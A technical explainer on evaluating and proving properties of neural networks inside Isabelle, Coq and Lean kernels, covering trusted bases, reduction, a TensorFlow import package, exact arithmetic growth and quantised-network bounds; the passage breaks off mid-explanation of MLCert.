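# Running neural networks inside proof assistant kernels

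## Proof assistant kernels and neural network inference

A proof assistant is a program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal logic. It accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from the rules of that logic. Three of the best known are Isabelle, Coq (Rocq since 2025) and Lean. Mathematicians use them to check long proofs, and engineers use them to verify processors, compilers and operating systems. A trained neural network is a mathematical function built from multiplications, additions and comparisons, so a user can define one inside the logic and prove statements about it. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks in Lean, and its bibliography lists earlier formalisations in Coq and in Isabelle/HOL, the version of Isabelle for higher-order logic.

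The most basic statement of this kind gives a network's output on one input. To prove it, the proof assistant has to carry out the network's arithmetic in a way that produces a theorem. Machine learning engineers call running a trained network "inference". Below, the word has its meaning from logic, a single step of a proof, and a "forward pass" is one computation of a network's output from one input.

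### The kernel and the trusted base

A proof assistant's kernel checks every inference, and all the system's theorems depend on it. The design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner's group announced in 1975, as Lawrence Paulson recounts in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). Its programming language, ML, has abstract types, whose values only a fixed set of functions can create. Milner made "theorem" such a type, with the inference rules as its functions. Any value of that type must therefore be derived from axioms or earlier theorems by the rules, whatever the rest of the program does. Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019), in *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, point out that even tactics, the programs that search for proofs, lie outside Isabelle's kernel. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a proof attempt fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

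Milner's design also eliminated stored proofs. His earlier system had stored them in full and kept running out of memory on a machine that could address little more than 1 MB, according to *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022). By default, Isabelle still performs the proof steps and keeps only the theorem. Coq and Lean instead store each proof as a term, which a separate small program can check again later. Logicians call this property the de Bruijn criterion.

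The aim of a proof assistant kernel is a small trusted base, meaning the software and hardware that must be correct for a theorem to be believable. For an ordinary Lean proof, ammkrn's list in *Type Checking in Lean 4* includes the soundness of the logic, the program that checks the proof, and the operating system and hardware underneath. The list omits Lean's compiler because the kernel checks proofs without compiling them.

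Even a small kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week, each of which allowed a proof of any statement, including false ones. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Ramana Kumar found the second, which got past even the procedure that the developers recommend for suspicious proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not share that bug, but according to the notes for the next Lean (2026) release, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Both attacks required malice, so they are little evidence about the reliability of an honest calculation with a network. They are still a reason to check important results with several kernels, and Lean now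 ships with five.

No kernel can check that a definition means what its author intended. Paulson considers this the most important remaining worry, and a bigger one when the formal object represents something in the real world. For example, if the program that imports a neural network's weights transposes a matrix, the kernel will accept valid theorems about the wrong network.

### How a kernel computes

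In Coq and Lean, a proposition is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Both kernels treat two terms as equal if they compute to the same value by the logic's own rules, and this process of computing is reduction. The Rocq Prover manual gives the main rules Greek names:

- beta substitutes an argument into the body of a function
- delta replaces a name by its definition
- zeta substitutes the value of a local "let" definition
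- iota picks the matching branch of a case distinction, or unfolds one round of a recursive function

Lean has the same four and adds a rule for quotient types.

The manual's example is 1 + 1 = 2, with natural numbers built from zero by a successor operation S. Delta replaces the plus sign with its recursive definition, in which 0 + m is m and S(p) + m is S(p + m). Since 1 is S(0), one round of recursion turns 1 + 1 into S(0 + 1), and a second turns that into S(1), which is 2. Both sides are now the same term, so the kernel treats 1 + 1 = 2 as the same statement as 2 = 2 and accepts the same trivial proof, reflexivity. The stored proof contains none of the intermediate steps, and the kernel recomputes them each time it checks the theorem.

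This kind of addition takes a number of steps equal to the first number, which would be far too slow for a network's weights. Practical developments use binary numbers or arithmetic built into the kernel. Lean's kernel can add, multiply, divide and compare natural numbers of any size directly, though ammkrn notes that this probably requires trusting a library for large integers.

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in notion of equality by computation. Its standard tool for calculation is the simplifier, which rewrites terms using equations that are already theorems. The kernel performs each rewriting step as an inference, and rewriting a term t to t′ produces the theorem t ≡ t′. Of the three evaluators Haftmann describes in *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories* (2025), the simplifier is the most trustworthy, but compiled code is much faster.

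### A small network by hand

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. A layer with n inputs and m outputs computes

$$y = f(Wx + b)$$

where x is the vector of inputs, W an m × n matrix of weights, b a vector of m biases and f a simple function that acts on each entry separately. The commonest f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each output starts from its bias and adds n products of a weight and an input, so it costs n multiply-accumulates (one multiplication followed by one addition), and the layer costs m × n. A network that takes a 28 × 28 pixel image through 128 neurons to 10 outputs needs 784 × 128 + 128 × 10 = 101,632 of them for one forward pass.

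Here is a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 x_1 - x_2 + \tfrac14)$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac14)$$
$$y = -2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$$

Evaluating net takes four multiply-accumulates in the first layer and two in the second. A kernel could prove that net(1, 1) = 3/2 by reducing the left-hand side as follows.

1. Delta replaces "net" by its definition, and beta puts 1 in place of both inputs. The term is now −2·ReLU(½·1 − 1·1 + ¼) + 2·ReLU(1·1 + ½·1 − ¼) − 1.
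2. The argument of the first ReLU reduces from ½ − 1 + ¼ to −½ + ¼, and then to −¼.
3. The argument of the second reduces from 1 + ½ − ¼ to 3/2 − ¼, and then to 5/4.
4. Delta and beta unfold ReLU(−¼) to "if 0 ≤ −¼ then −¼ else 0". The comparison reduces to false, and iota picks the second branch, 0.
5. In ReLU(5/4) the comparison reduces to true, which leaves 5/4.
6. The output −2·0 + 2·(5/4) − 1 reduces to 5/2 − 1, and then to 3/2.

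The two sides now match, so reflexivity proves the theorem. The order of the steps can vary, and each line of arithmetic consists of many smaller reductions. To add −½ and ¼ by the schoolbook rule, the kernel multiplies out to −2/8 and then must cancel the common factor. If the definition of addition omits this step, the result may equal the expected fraction but be written with different numbers, and reflexivity then fails even though the statement is true.

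In Isabelle, each of the six lines would be an equation proved as a theorem, and transitivity would join the six equations into one. The Isabelle reference manual documents a notation for writing such chains by hand, though the simplifier would normally find all the steps in a calculation like this.

The theorem applies to the exact model, which computes over rational numbers without rounding. A deployed network usually computes in float32, the 32-bit floating-point format, and rounds intermediate results. On this input float32 would also give exactly 3/2, because every number involved is a short binary fraction, but with trained weights it rarely gives the exact result.

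### Other ways to accept a computed result

Step-by-step reduction of a full-size network is slow, and proof assistants offer several alternatives, some of which enlarge the trusted base.

Reflection means proving a statement by running a decision program inside the prover. The program comes with a proof that it returns "true" only when the statement holds, so the kernel can establish the statement by reducing the program to "true". Lean's "decide" tactic, described in the Lean reference manual, does this on a small scale.

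Native evaluation compiles a term to machine code, runs it and accepts the result as part of a proof. It can be far faster than reduction, but it adds the compiler and any hand-written replacements for library functions to the trusted base. Since version 4.29.0, Lean's standard tactics for native evaluation have recorded each result as a separate axiom.

An oracle is a program whose answer Isabelle accepts as a theorem without kernel inferences. Isabelle's *Documentation of oracles and their syntax* (1996) describes oracles as trusted external reasoners and requires each resulting theorem to include a record of the call. This record shows that an oracle was used, but not whether its answer was right.

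A postulate, or axiom, is a statement that the user assumes without proof. Lean's kernel checks that it is well formed and then accepts it, whether or not it is true. A Lean command lists the postulates that a theorem depends on. An assumption such as "this network outputs 3/2" would appear in that list, and it would not be one of the three that the Lean manual treats as standard.

A certificate is data from an untrusted program that lets a simpler checker confirm the program's answer. In Haftmann's example of exact division, fast compiled code finds the quotient, and Isabelle multiplies it by the divisor to check that the result is the original number. If the quotient is wrong, the check fails and Isabelle proves no theorem. A verified checker is a certificate-checking program with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness.

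### One input, a test set, a region

The equation net(1, 1) = 3/2 is a statement about one input. A claim about accuracy on a finite test set is similar but covers more inputs, so in principle a kernel can check it by running the network on each one. Suppose the small network should compute logical AND, with a positive output meaning "true". On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) it outputs −3/2, −1, −1/2 and 3/2, so it gets all four right, and a kernel can prove this with four forward passes. For the image network above, 10,000 test images would take about a billion multiply-accumulates.

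Checking that a property holds for every input in a region is harder. For example, the claim that the output stays above −2 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1 covers infinitely many inputs, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ pairs if only float32 values count. Samples can also miss lower outputs. The lowest of the four outputs above is −3/2, but the output at (¼, 0) is −7/4.

One remedy is to compute with intervals instead of numbers. If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the argument of the first ReLU lies in [−¾, ¾] and that of the second in [−¼, 5/4]. So h₁ lies in [0, ¾], h₂ in [0, 5/4], and the output in [−5/2, 3/2]. These bounds are correct, and a kernel can prove them with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes. The upper bound on the output is exact, but the lower bound is too weak to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. The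 output would reach the lower bound only if h₁ were ¾ and h₂ were 0, but h₁ reaches ¾ only at (1, 0), where h₂ is also ¾.

A short symbolic argument does better. If h₁ is zero, the output is 2h₂ − 1, which is at least −1. Otherwise h₁ equals ½x₁ − x₂ + ¼. Now h₂ is at least 0 and also at least x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼, so it is at least half of that second expression:

$$h_2 \ge \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 - \tfrac18$$

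Subtracting cancels x₁ and leaves h₁ − h₂ ≤ 3/8 − (5/4)x₂, which is at most 3/8. The output, −2(h₁ − h₂) − 1, is therefore at least −7/4 everywhere in the square. It equals −7/4 at (¼, 0), so no better bound exists.

The only inventive step there was choosing one half as the multiplier, and that number is a small certificate. An outside program can search for such multipliers by any method, as verifiers for much larger networks do, and the kernel only has to check the resulting inequalities.

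## TensorFlow classifiers in Isabelle/HOL

*Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* (Brucker and Stell, 2023) presented a prototype that imports networks trained in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, into Isabelle. Brucker and Stell tried it on a network that reads digits from a dot-matrix display. The prototype has since grown into a package in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle developments. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) gives the package's full source with a manual and examples. The example networks are tiny, but users can do the same calculation with kernel inferences or compiled code and see clearly what each adds to the trusted base.

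### From a TensorFlow file to a definition

A user trains a network in Python and saves it in the format of TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of the library. This produces a JSON file that describes the layers and training settings, and a binary file that contains the weights and biases. The JSON file lists the blocks of weights and biases in the order they appear in the binary file, and gives only a name, shape and number format for each.

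The example in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory TensorFlow_Import* is a single neuron with two inputs. Its binary file has 12 bytes, enough for two weights and a bias in float32. Each number has its lowest byte first. The first weight corresponds to the bytes AA 6B 97 C0, so the importer has to read them as the hexadecimal number C0976BAA. The top bit is 1, which makes the weight negative. The next eight bits are the exponent, 129, and the last 23 bits are the fraction, 1,534,890. The format subtracts 127 from the exponent, so the value is

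$$-\left(1 + \frac{1534890}{2^{23}}\right)\cdot 2^{129-127} = -\frac{4961749}{2^{20}} \approx -4.7319$$

The other weight is about −4.6107 and the bias about 2.2737. The weighted sum is positive only when both inputs are 0, so the neuron computes logical NOR.

The importer writes these numbers as decimals, and Isabelle treats each decimal as an exact fraction. In the compass network described below, the first weight becomes 3342313/5000000. This fraction cannot equal the original float32 weight, because every float32 number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two.

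A second function turns the combined file into a list of layers, each with its number of units, activation function, weights and biases. Finally, an encoder creates the Isabelle definitions. The user picks the encoder in the import command:

`import_TensorFlow compass file model/model.json as seq_layer_list`

Without the last two words, Isabelle gets only a logical copy of the JSON file, including the learning rate. Other encoders build a graph or a sequence of layers. The importer recognises 18 activation functions but only three kinds of layer: input, output and dense (every unit connected to every input), so it cannot import convolutional networks or transformers.

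The parser and decoder are ordinary ML programs outside the kernel, so the kernel cannot catch their mistakes. The transposed matrix mentioned in the previous section is a real risk here because the importer must transpose the compass network's first weight matrix. TensorFlow stores it as nine rows of three, but the list model needs three rows of nine.

The package guards against such mistakes in two ways. First, it automatically proves that the new definitions are well formed. A dense layer must have at least one unit, one bias and one row of weights per unit, and rows as long as the layer's input. Its activation function must also be in the activation table. These checks would catch a forgotten transposition in the compass network, but not in a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

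The other defence is to import test inputs with TensorFlow's predictions for them and prove that the Isabelle network matches those predictions within a tolerance such as 0.001. This would also catch most transpositions in square layers, though it tests only a few inputs.

### The graph model and the layer model

The graph model is the usual textbook one. A vertex is an input, a neuron or an output. Each neuron has a bias, an identifying number and an activation function, and each edge has a weight. The graph must be finite, without loops or parallel edges, and every edge must run from a lower identifying number to a higher one, which rules out cycles. The compass network has 9 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 4 output neurons. Its graph has 20 vertices and 43 edges because the model adds a separate output vertex after each output neuron.

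To compute an output, the prediction function starts from the edge into the output vertex and works backwards. The value of an edge from an input is that input times the edge's weight. For an edge from a neuron, the function computes the values of all the edges into that neuron. It then adds these values and the bias, applies the activation function, and multiplies the result by the weight of the outgoing edge.

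This definition is easy to compare with a diagram but slow to run. The function does not store intermediate results, so it recomputes a neuron for every edge that leaves it. One compass output takes 31 edge evaluations, and all four take 124, although the graph has 43 edges. The repetition multiplies with depth, so in a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, computing one output would mean computing each neuron of the first hidden layer 10,000 times.

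If an input to a hidden neuron is missing, the graph function counts it as zero and still reports success. A theorem about such a prediction would be valid, but a user might easily misread it.

The layer model passes a whole list of numbers from one layer to the next and computes each neuron once. If the list has the wrong length, the model returns "None" instead of a prediction. The activation function acts on the whole list, which allows functions such as softmax, where each output depends on all the entries. The corresponding prediction function for the graph model is still a placeholder that returns an error on every input.

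Brucker and Stell recommend the list version of the layer model for verifying a particular network. They also provide a version with vectors and matrices, which suits general theorems better, and prove that the two versions agree.

### What each evaluation mode trusts

Even the well-formedness proof requires some computation, at least to count the weights in each row. The `nn_proof_mode` setting determines how the importer does this. The importer uses the proof method `code_simp` in "safe" mode, `normalization` in "nbe" mode (the default), and `eval` in "eval" mode. In "skip" mode it omits the statements, and in "sorry" mode it accepts them without proof. Users can also call the three proof methods directly, as the example theories often do.

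All three methods start from the same equations, which are theorems of Isabelle/HOL. They differ in how they apply them.

`code_simp` gives the equations to the simplifier, so it adds nothing to the trusted base.

`normalization` uses normalization by evaluation. Isabelle translates the equations and the term into ML functions, runs them and converts the result back into a term. Unlike `eval`, this method can handle terms that contain variables or unspecified functions. It is fairly fast, but Haftmann calls the amount of code users must trust "considerable".

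`eval` translates the statement into an ML program, compiles it, runs it and checks that the answer is "true". This is the fastest method, but it works only on statements without free variables. Isabelle collects and preprocesses the equations inside the logic, then translates them into an intermediate language and prints ML source code outside it. A user of `eval` has to trust these last two steps.

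`eval` also depends on the code generator's settings, which let a user replace a logical operation with ML code, for instance to use the machine's own integers. Isabelle does not prove that the replacement is correct, and a wrong one can make a false statement evaluate to "true". Haftmann therefore warns against using such replacements frivolously. Relying on the ML compiler requires less extra trust in Isabelle than the equivalent would elsewhere, because the kernel is an ML program and already depends on that compiler.

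Isabelle implements `normalization` and `eval` as oracles, and it records the oracle call in every theorem derived from their results. The package's examples contain six imports with well-formedness proofs. All six use "eval" mode, so the examples rely on compiled code even before the first lemma about a prediction.

### The compass network

The compass network classifies a 3 × 3 black-and-white picture of an arrow as pointing north-west, north-east, south-east or south-west. It has 46 parameters, and a forward pass takes 39 multiply-accumulates. Neither layer has a nonlinear activation function, so each output is a weighted sum of the nine pixels plus a constant.

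In the north-west arrow, every pixel is 1 except the middle pixels of the right and bottom edges. With the weights in the graph version, the four outputs are about 1.10, −1.37, −1.69 and −0.88. The first is the largest, so the network classifies the image as "north-west".

In the graph version, `normalization` proves that the network agrees with TensorFlow's predictions on four inputs to within 0.0001. It also proves that the imported neurons and edges equal a list that Brucker and Stell wrote by hand. The simplifier then extends this equality to the whole network, but it uses the earlier lemmas, so the result still depends on the oracle.

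The list version uses `normalization` for the comparison with TensorFlow, and `eval` for the check of the whole imported test file and the four classifications. The matrix version uses `eval` for all of these. In both versions, simplification proves the supporting facts, such as that the network has nine inputs. The list version includes a handwritten compass network, but its weights differ from those in the graph version, and no lemma connects it to the imported network.

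Proving one of these classifications takes a single forward pass of 39 multiply-accumulates, which the simplifier should handle easily. However, none of the examples uses `code_simp` for this, so they provide no evidence of how far the kernel-only method would scale.

### The line classifier

The second example is a network that classifies a 2 × 2 greyscale picture as containing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. Pixel values range from 0 (white) to 1 (black). The network has 4 inputs, 16 hidden units and 3 outputs, for a total of 131 parameters and 112 multiply-accumulates. Its hidden units use a step function, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise.

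Its central lemma, `grid_closed`, replaces the whole network with one formula. The formula first combines the four pixels into a single number:

$$y = 2(x_3 + 2x_2 + 4x_1 + 8x_0)$$

The outputs then depend only on comparisons of y with the odd numbers 5, 7, 9, 11, 19, 21, 23 and 25. After simplification, the rule is:

- the second output is 1 if 5 < y ≤ 7 or 23 < y ≤ 25
- the third output is 1 if 9 < y ≤ 11 or 19 < y ≤ 21
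- the first output is 1 in all other cases

Brucker and Stell prove that exactly one output is 1 for every possible input. The formula also shows that the network treats the four pixels as the digits of a binary number from 0 to 15. The two lines of one orientation have the numbers 3 and 12, and those of the other have 5 and 10. The network classifies these four numbers as lines and the rest as "no line".

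Four more lemmas show that small changes in brightness do not affect the answer. The first covers every picture with x₃ and x₂ between 0.96 and 1 and x₁ and x₀ between 0 and 0.04. For these pictures y lies between 5.76 and 6.96, so the second output is always 1. The margin of 0.04 is close to the largest possible, because if all four pixels may be off by ε, y can reach 6 + 24ε, which stays within the limit of 7 only if ε is at most 1/24 (about 0.042).

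The second lemma covers the parallel line with the same margins. The third covers a line of the other orientation with a margin of 0.05, and y can reach exactly 11, the largest value allowed. The fourth allows white pixels up to 0.1 and black pixels down to 0.96, and y can reach exactly 21, also the largest value allowed.

The formula also makes it easy to find inputs that the network misclassifies. Suppose only x₂ is black and x₀ is a barely visible grey of 0.07. Then y is 5.12 and the network classifies the picture as a line. Brucker and Stell describe a similar mistake, in which the network classifies a picture as a horizontal line although the upper right pixel is only 0.05. In the formula, one pixel of 0.05 changes y by at most 0.8, too little to change the answer for an otherwise black-and-white picture. Either their picture contains other grey pixels or the example comes from a different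 network.

In the list version, the simplifier and related methods prove all of this without a direct call to an oracle. They also prove that the network matches TensorFlow's predictions to within 0.000001 on every picture in the imported test file. These proofs are the package's best evidence for kernel-checked reasoning about a network, and the brightness lemmas cover infinitely many inputs. The matrix version proves the same formula using `normalization`, so most of its later lemmas depend on an oracle.

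However, the line classifier is an unusually easy case because all eight comparisons involve the same number y and the coefficients are small integers, which ordinary training rarely produces. In general, 16 step units with four inputs can divide the input space into as many as 2,517 regions, and a formula for the network may need a separate case for each.

### Lemmas that depend on an oracle

The five example theories contain 76 lemmas in total. The table counts each lemma once, by how its proof depends on an oracle. "Indirect" means the proof uses another lemma from the same theory whose proof calls `eval` or `normalization`.

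| Example | Lemmas | `eval` | `normalization` | Indirect | No visible call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass, graph | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Compass, lists | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Compass, matrices | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Lines, lists | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Lines, matrices | 25 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Total | 76 | 11 | 11 | 19 | 35 |

At least 41 of the 76 lemmas therefore rest on an oracle. The true number is probably slightly higher, because two of the compass lemmas in the last column use the well-formedness theorem from the import, which was proved in "eval" mode. Many of the other lemmas in that column are minor facts, such as the contents of an imported list.

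Every compass lemma that compares a prediction with TensorFlow or classifies an arrow depends on an oracle, so trusting these lemmas mainly means trusting Isabelle's code generator and evaluator. The kernel does comparable work only in the list version of the line classifier. The compass lemmas are still not doubtful in practice, because the calculations are small and anyone can repeat them with ordinary software.

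The archive's examples do not include the digit classifier from the 2023 paper. A collection of definitions in the compass theory is still named `digits_defs`, probably a leftover from that classifier. Brucker and Stell published the paper's formalization separately.

The package's manual and examples and the abstracts of the 2023 paper and Stell's thesis give no running times and no limit on network size. On speed, the manual says only that `eval` is often much faster than the alternatives. For scale, the image network in the previous section needs about 900 times as many multiply-accumulates as the line classifier.

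### Closed forms, intervals and refinement

Stell's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Exeter, *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*, develops three methods for proving properties of a network over a whole region of inputs. The closed-form method runs the network on symbols instead of numbers to obtain an exact formula, as in the line classifier. Properties of the network often follow from this formula by simplification, but the number of cases makes the method difficult to use.

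Interval analysis avoids the cases by computing a lower and an upper bound for every unit. Stell proves that the interval version of the network agrees with the network itself when each interval is a single point, and that shrinking the input intervals never widens the output interval. Together, these facts guarantee that the bounds contain every real output, though the bounds may still be too loose to prove the desired property.

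Interval refinement tightens loose bounds by cutting the region into pieces and bounding each piece separately. Stell also proves that the networks are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Smaller pieces therefore give tighter bounds, which can come as close to the exact range as the user wants.

For example, the claim about the small network from the previous section was that its output stays above −2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, but plain intervals gave a lower bound of only −5/2.

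1. Cutting the square at x₁ = ½ gives a lower bound of −2 on each half. This is better, but the claim requires a bound strictly above −2.
2. Cutting both halves again gives four strips with lower bounds of −7/4, −2, −7/4 and −3/2. Only the second strip, with x₁ between ¼ and ½, still fails.
3. Cutting that strip at x₁ = 3/8 gives bounds of −15/8 and −7/4, so the claim now holds on all five strips.

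The proof consists of interval calculations and the fact that the five strips cover the square, so it needs no symbolic reasoning about how the two hidden units interact. The list of cuts serves as a certificate, and any of Isabelle's three evaluation methods could in principle do the arithmetic.

Refinement takes much more computation when a network has many inputs. Halving every side of a region gives 4 pieces for two inputs, 512 for the compass network's nine, and about 10²³⁶ for the image network's 784 pixels. A good strategy cuts only where the bounds are loose. In the example, cuts along x₁ alone were enough. But if the output depends strongly on many inputs at once, the number of pieces grows exponentially however the cuts are chosen.

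## Representing weights and activations as logical terms

To define a network in a proof assistant, a user must choose a type for its numbers. The type determines whether the kernel can evaluate the network and, if it can, how long the numbers become.

### Real numbers

Most theorems about neural networks concern real numbers, but a real number generally has no finite description. Lean's mathematical library represents one as a class of rational sequences with the same limit, which suits calculus but is hard to compute with. For example, ReLU requires testing whether 0 ≤ x. If a program has only successively closer approximations of x, it may never be able to rule out that an x close to zero is slightly negative.

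Coq has a similar obstacle. Its standard library long introduced addition of reals as a postulate, and it hides the newer definition from reduction. Delta reduction therefore cannot unfold addition, so 1 + 1 over the reals stays 1 + 1.

A change of type can remove the obstacle. *An Agentic Formalization for Certified Quantum Neural Network Design* (2026) describes a Lean library that needs facts about a finite set of matrices containing the coefficient 1/√2. Lean's kernel cannot decide whether two real numbers are equal, so the library uses numbers of the form a + b√2 instead, where a and b are rational. Products keep this form:

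$$(a + b\sqrt2)(c + d\sqrt2) = (ac + 2bd) + (ad + bc)\sqrt2$$

Each number is a pair of fractions, so 1/√2 is (0, ½). Two numbers are equal exactly when their pairs match, so Lean's "decide" tactic can check the facts by reduction alone.

Users can also keep the real numbers and avoid evaluation. *Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) defines networks over the reals and proves that a ReLU network equals a piecewise affine function, which follows a different linear formula in each of several regions. Within one region, a bound on the output is a linear inequality, which Coq's `lra` tactic can prove while treating the inputs as unknowns.

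In Isabelle, Brucker and Stell give their weights the type `real`, but `eval` can still compute predictions because the imported weights are all fractions and the code generator stores real numbers as fractions. This works as long as every operation in the network turns fractions into fractions, as addition, multiplication, ReLU and the step function do.

### A perceptron that would not evaluate

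Rational arithmetic is computable, but that does not guarantee that Coq will reduce a neuron's output to a number. In *Neural Network Verification for the Masses (of AI graduates)*, Komendantskaya, Stewart and colleagues (2019) define a single neuron in Coq with two weights of 2/10 and a threshold of 2/10. They chose rationals because real numbers are hard to work with in Coq. When they evaluated the neuron on the input (1, 1), Coq printed a few hundred lines of partly evaluated code instead of a number. They also could not prove by simplification that the output is 1, and concluded that interactive provers are largely unusable for checking individual networks.

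Komendantskaya and colleagues declared the neuron as a lemma and closed it with `Qed`, which makes Coq hide its body. This is probably why the printed code still contains the name `Perceptron` where the weights should be. Hiding the body is sensible for a proof, because normally only the proof's existence matters, but here the body contained the weights. Closing the lemma with `Defined` should let Coq unfold the name and return 1.

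Evaluation would also have exposed a mistake. The neuron is meant to compute logical AND, but on the input (1, 0) its weighted sum is 2/10, which reaches the threshold, so by the paper's definitions it outputs 1 and computes OR.

### How digits grow with depth

Exact arithmetic never rounds, so its numbers get longer as they pass through the network. For float32 weights, the growth is easy to calculate.

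A float32 number whose absolute value lies between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ equals 2ᵉ⁻²³ times an integer of at most 24 bits. A weight between ½ and 1 is therefore a multiple of 2⁻²⁴. Smaller weights generally need a finer step. For example, a weight near 0.001 is a multiple of 2⁻³³.

Suppose the network's inputs are multiples of 2⁻ᵗ and the weights in layer i are multiples of 2 to the power −sᵢ. A product in the first layer is then a multiple of 2 to the power −(t + s₁). Adding such products does not require a finer step, and neither does adding a bias, unless the bias is extremely small. ReLU returns either the same number or zero. After L layers, the outputs are therefore multiples of

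$$2^{-(t + s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_L)}$$

If the activations stay close to 1 in size, the sum in the exponent is roughly the number of bits needed to write one activation. A layer adds at least 24 bits if it contains a weight below 1 that uses all 24 bits of its significand, and nearly every trained layer contains one. A 100-layer network therefore needs at least 2,400 bits per number, or about 3,300 if the smallest weights in each layer are near 0.001. Float32 hardware avoids this growth by rounding each result to 24 bits.

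The exact calculation is slow but feasible. A 2,400-bit number fills 38 machine words of 64 bits, and the average over all 100 layers is about 19 words. Multiplying a number by a 24-bit weight takes time proportional to the number's length, so the total time grows with the square of the depth. With efficient integer arithmetic, it might take a few tens of times as long as a calculation with single-word numbers.

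The numbers grow much faster when activations multiply each other. A transformer's attention layer multiplies two activations to get a score, then multiplies a third activation by that score. Even without the softmax, each layer roughly triples the length of the numbers, so after 12 layers a 24-bit input would grow to more than 12 million bits. An exact model of a transformer therefore has to round somewhere.

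Fractions whose denominators share no factors grow quickly even in a shallow network, because adding them multiplies their denominators together. A sum of thirds, fifths and sevenths, for example, needs the denominator 105. A sum of binary fractions needs only the largest denominator, since the smaller powers of two all divide it. Suppose that in the image network, with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, the pixels were whole numbers and every weight had a 24-bit denominator that shared no factors with the others. Each hidden neuron would then have a denominator of about 18,800 bits, and each output one of about 2.4 million bits.

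Trained weights do not have such denominators, but a careless definition of addition can have the same effect. Coq's standard rational addition multiplies the two denominators without cancelling common factors. In the perceptron above, 2/10 + 2/10 becomes 40/100. Adding 784 fractions that all have the denominator 2²⁴ would give a denominator of 2¹⁸⁸¹⁶. Coq has a separate function that reduces fractions, but it computes a greatest common divisor on each call.

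The decimals that Brucker and Stell import avoid the problem because their denominators all divide powers of ten. In the compass network, both layers have weights with up to nine decimal places, so for black-and-white images the outputs are multiples of 10⁻¹⁸. That precision takes about 60 bits after the binary point.

A simpler solution is to store each number as an integer m and an exponent q, meaning m × 2^q. Multiplication multiplies the integers and adds the exponents, while addition shifts one integer so that the exponents match, then adds. In *FloatLib*, George, Adkisson and Anandkumar (2026) use this form as the exact reference for their Lean library of floating-point arithmetic. They point out that a large gap between exponents also produces long integers. For instance, the exact sum of 2⁶⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁰ needs 121 bits. If the result will be rounded, their library can often keep just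 the leading bits and one extra bit that records whether any discarded bit was nonzero. They prove that this shortcut never changes the rounded result.

### Fixed-point and quantised networks

A fixed-point number is a whole number, called its code, times a scale that all numbers in a group share. With a scale of 2⁻⁴, for example, the code 13 means 13/16. Multiplying two fixed-point numbers multiplies the codes and adds the exponents of the scales. A quantised network stores its weights, and often its activations, in this kind of format, using few bits.

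A network quantized to signed 8-bit integers suits a kernel well. The product of two 8-bit codes fits in 16 bits, and the sum of 784 such products fits in 32. The network rounds each sum back to 8 bits before the next layer, so the numbers don't grow from layer to layer. This rounding is part of the network's definition, and a kernel can carry it out with integer division. A device that uses the same integer operations computes exactly the same codes as the kernel.

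However, the quantised network is a different function from the original. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) makes this explicit by interpreting one network over the reals, in float32 and in k-bit fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds to the nearest value the format allows. A theorem about one interpretation does not automatically hold for another. *TorchLean* similarly makes the number type a parameter, so one definition of a layer can apply to real numbers, float32 numbers or intervals.

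Proofs about quantised networks can leave out the scale. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) includes a theorem, checked by Lean's kernel, that concerns only the integer codes. A reader has to multiply by the scale to interpret the theorem as a statement about the network's actual values, and the formal proof does not cover that step.

### MLCert

Quantisation can also strengthen a theorem about a network's accuracy. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCert, a system for proving in Coq that a trained network will perform about as well on new examples as on known ones.

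The main theorem concerns a network trained on m independent examples. Let H be the set of all networks that the chosen weight format can represent, and |H| their number. The probability that the network's accuracy on the training set exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most

$$|H| \, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$$

The bound includes the factor |H| because training could have picked any member of H. If all the parameters take b bits in total, |H| is 2ᵇ, so using fewer bits gives a better bound. A second theorem, for a test set not used in training, omits the factor |H|.

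Bagnall and Stewart tested this on handwritten digits from the EMNIST data set, with 240,000 for training and 40,000 for testing. Both networks have 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units and 10 outputs. One has 2-bit weights and the other has 16-bit floating-point weights. Each bound in the table holds with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| Weights | Parameter bits | Training accuracy | True accuracy, bound from training set | Test accuracy | True accuracy, bound from test set |
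|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 | 92.5% | at least 77% | 92.6% | at least 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 | 95.8% | at least 53% | 95.7% | at least 94% |

Setting the probability to 10⁻⁹ and solving for ε reproduces these bounds:

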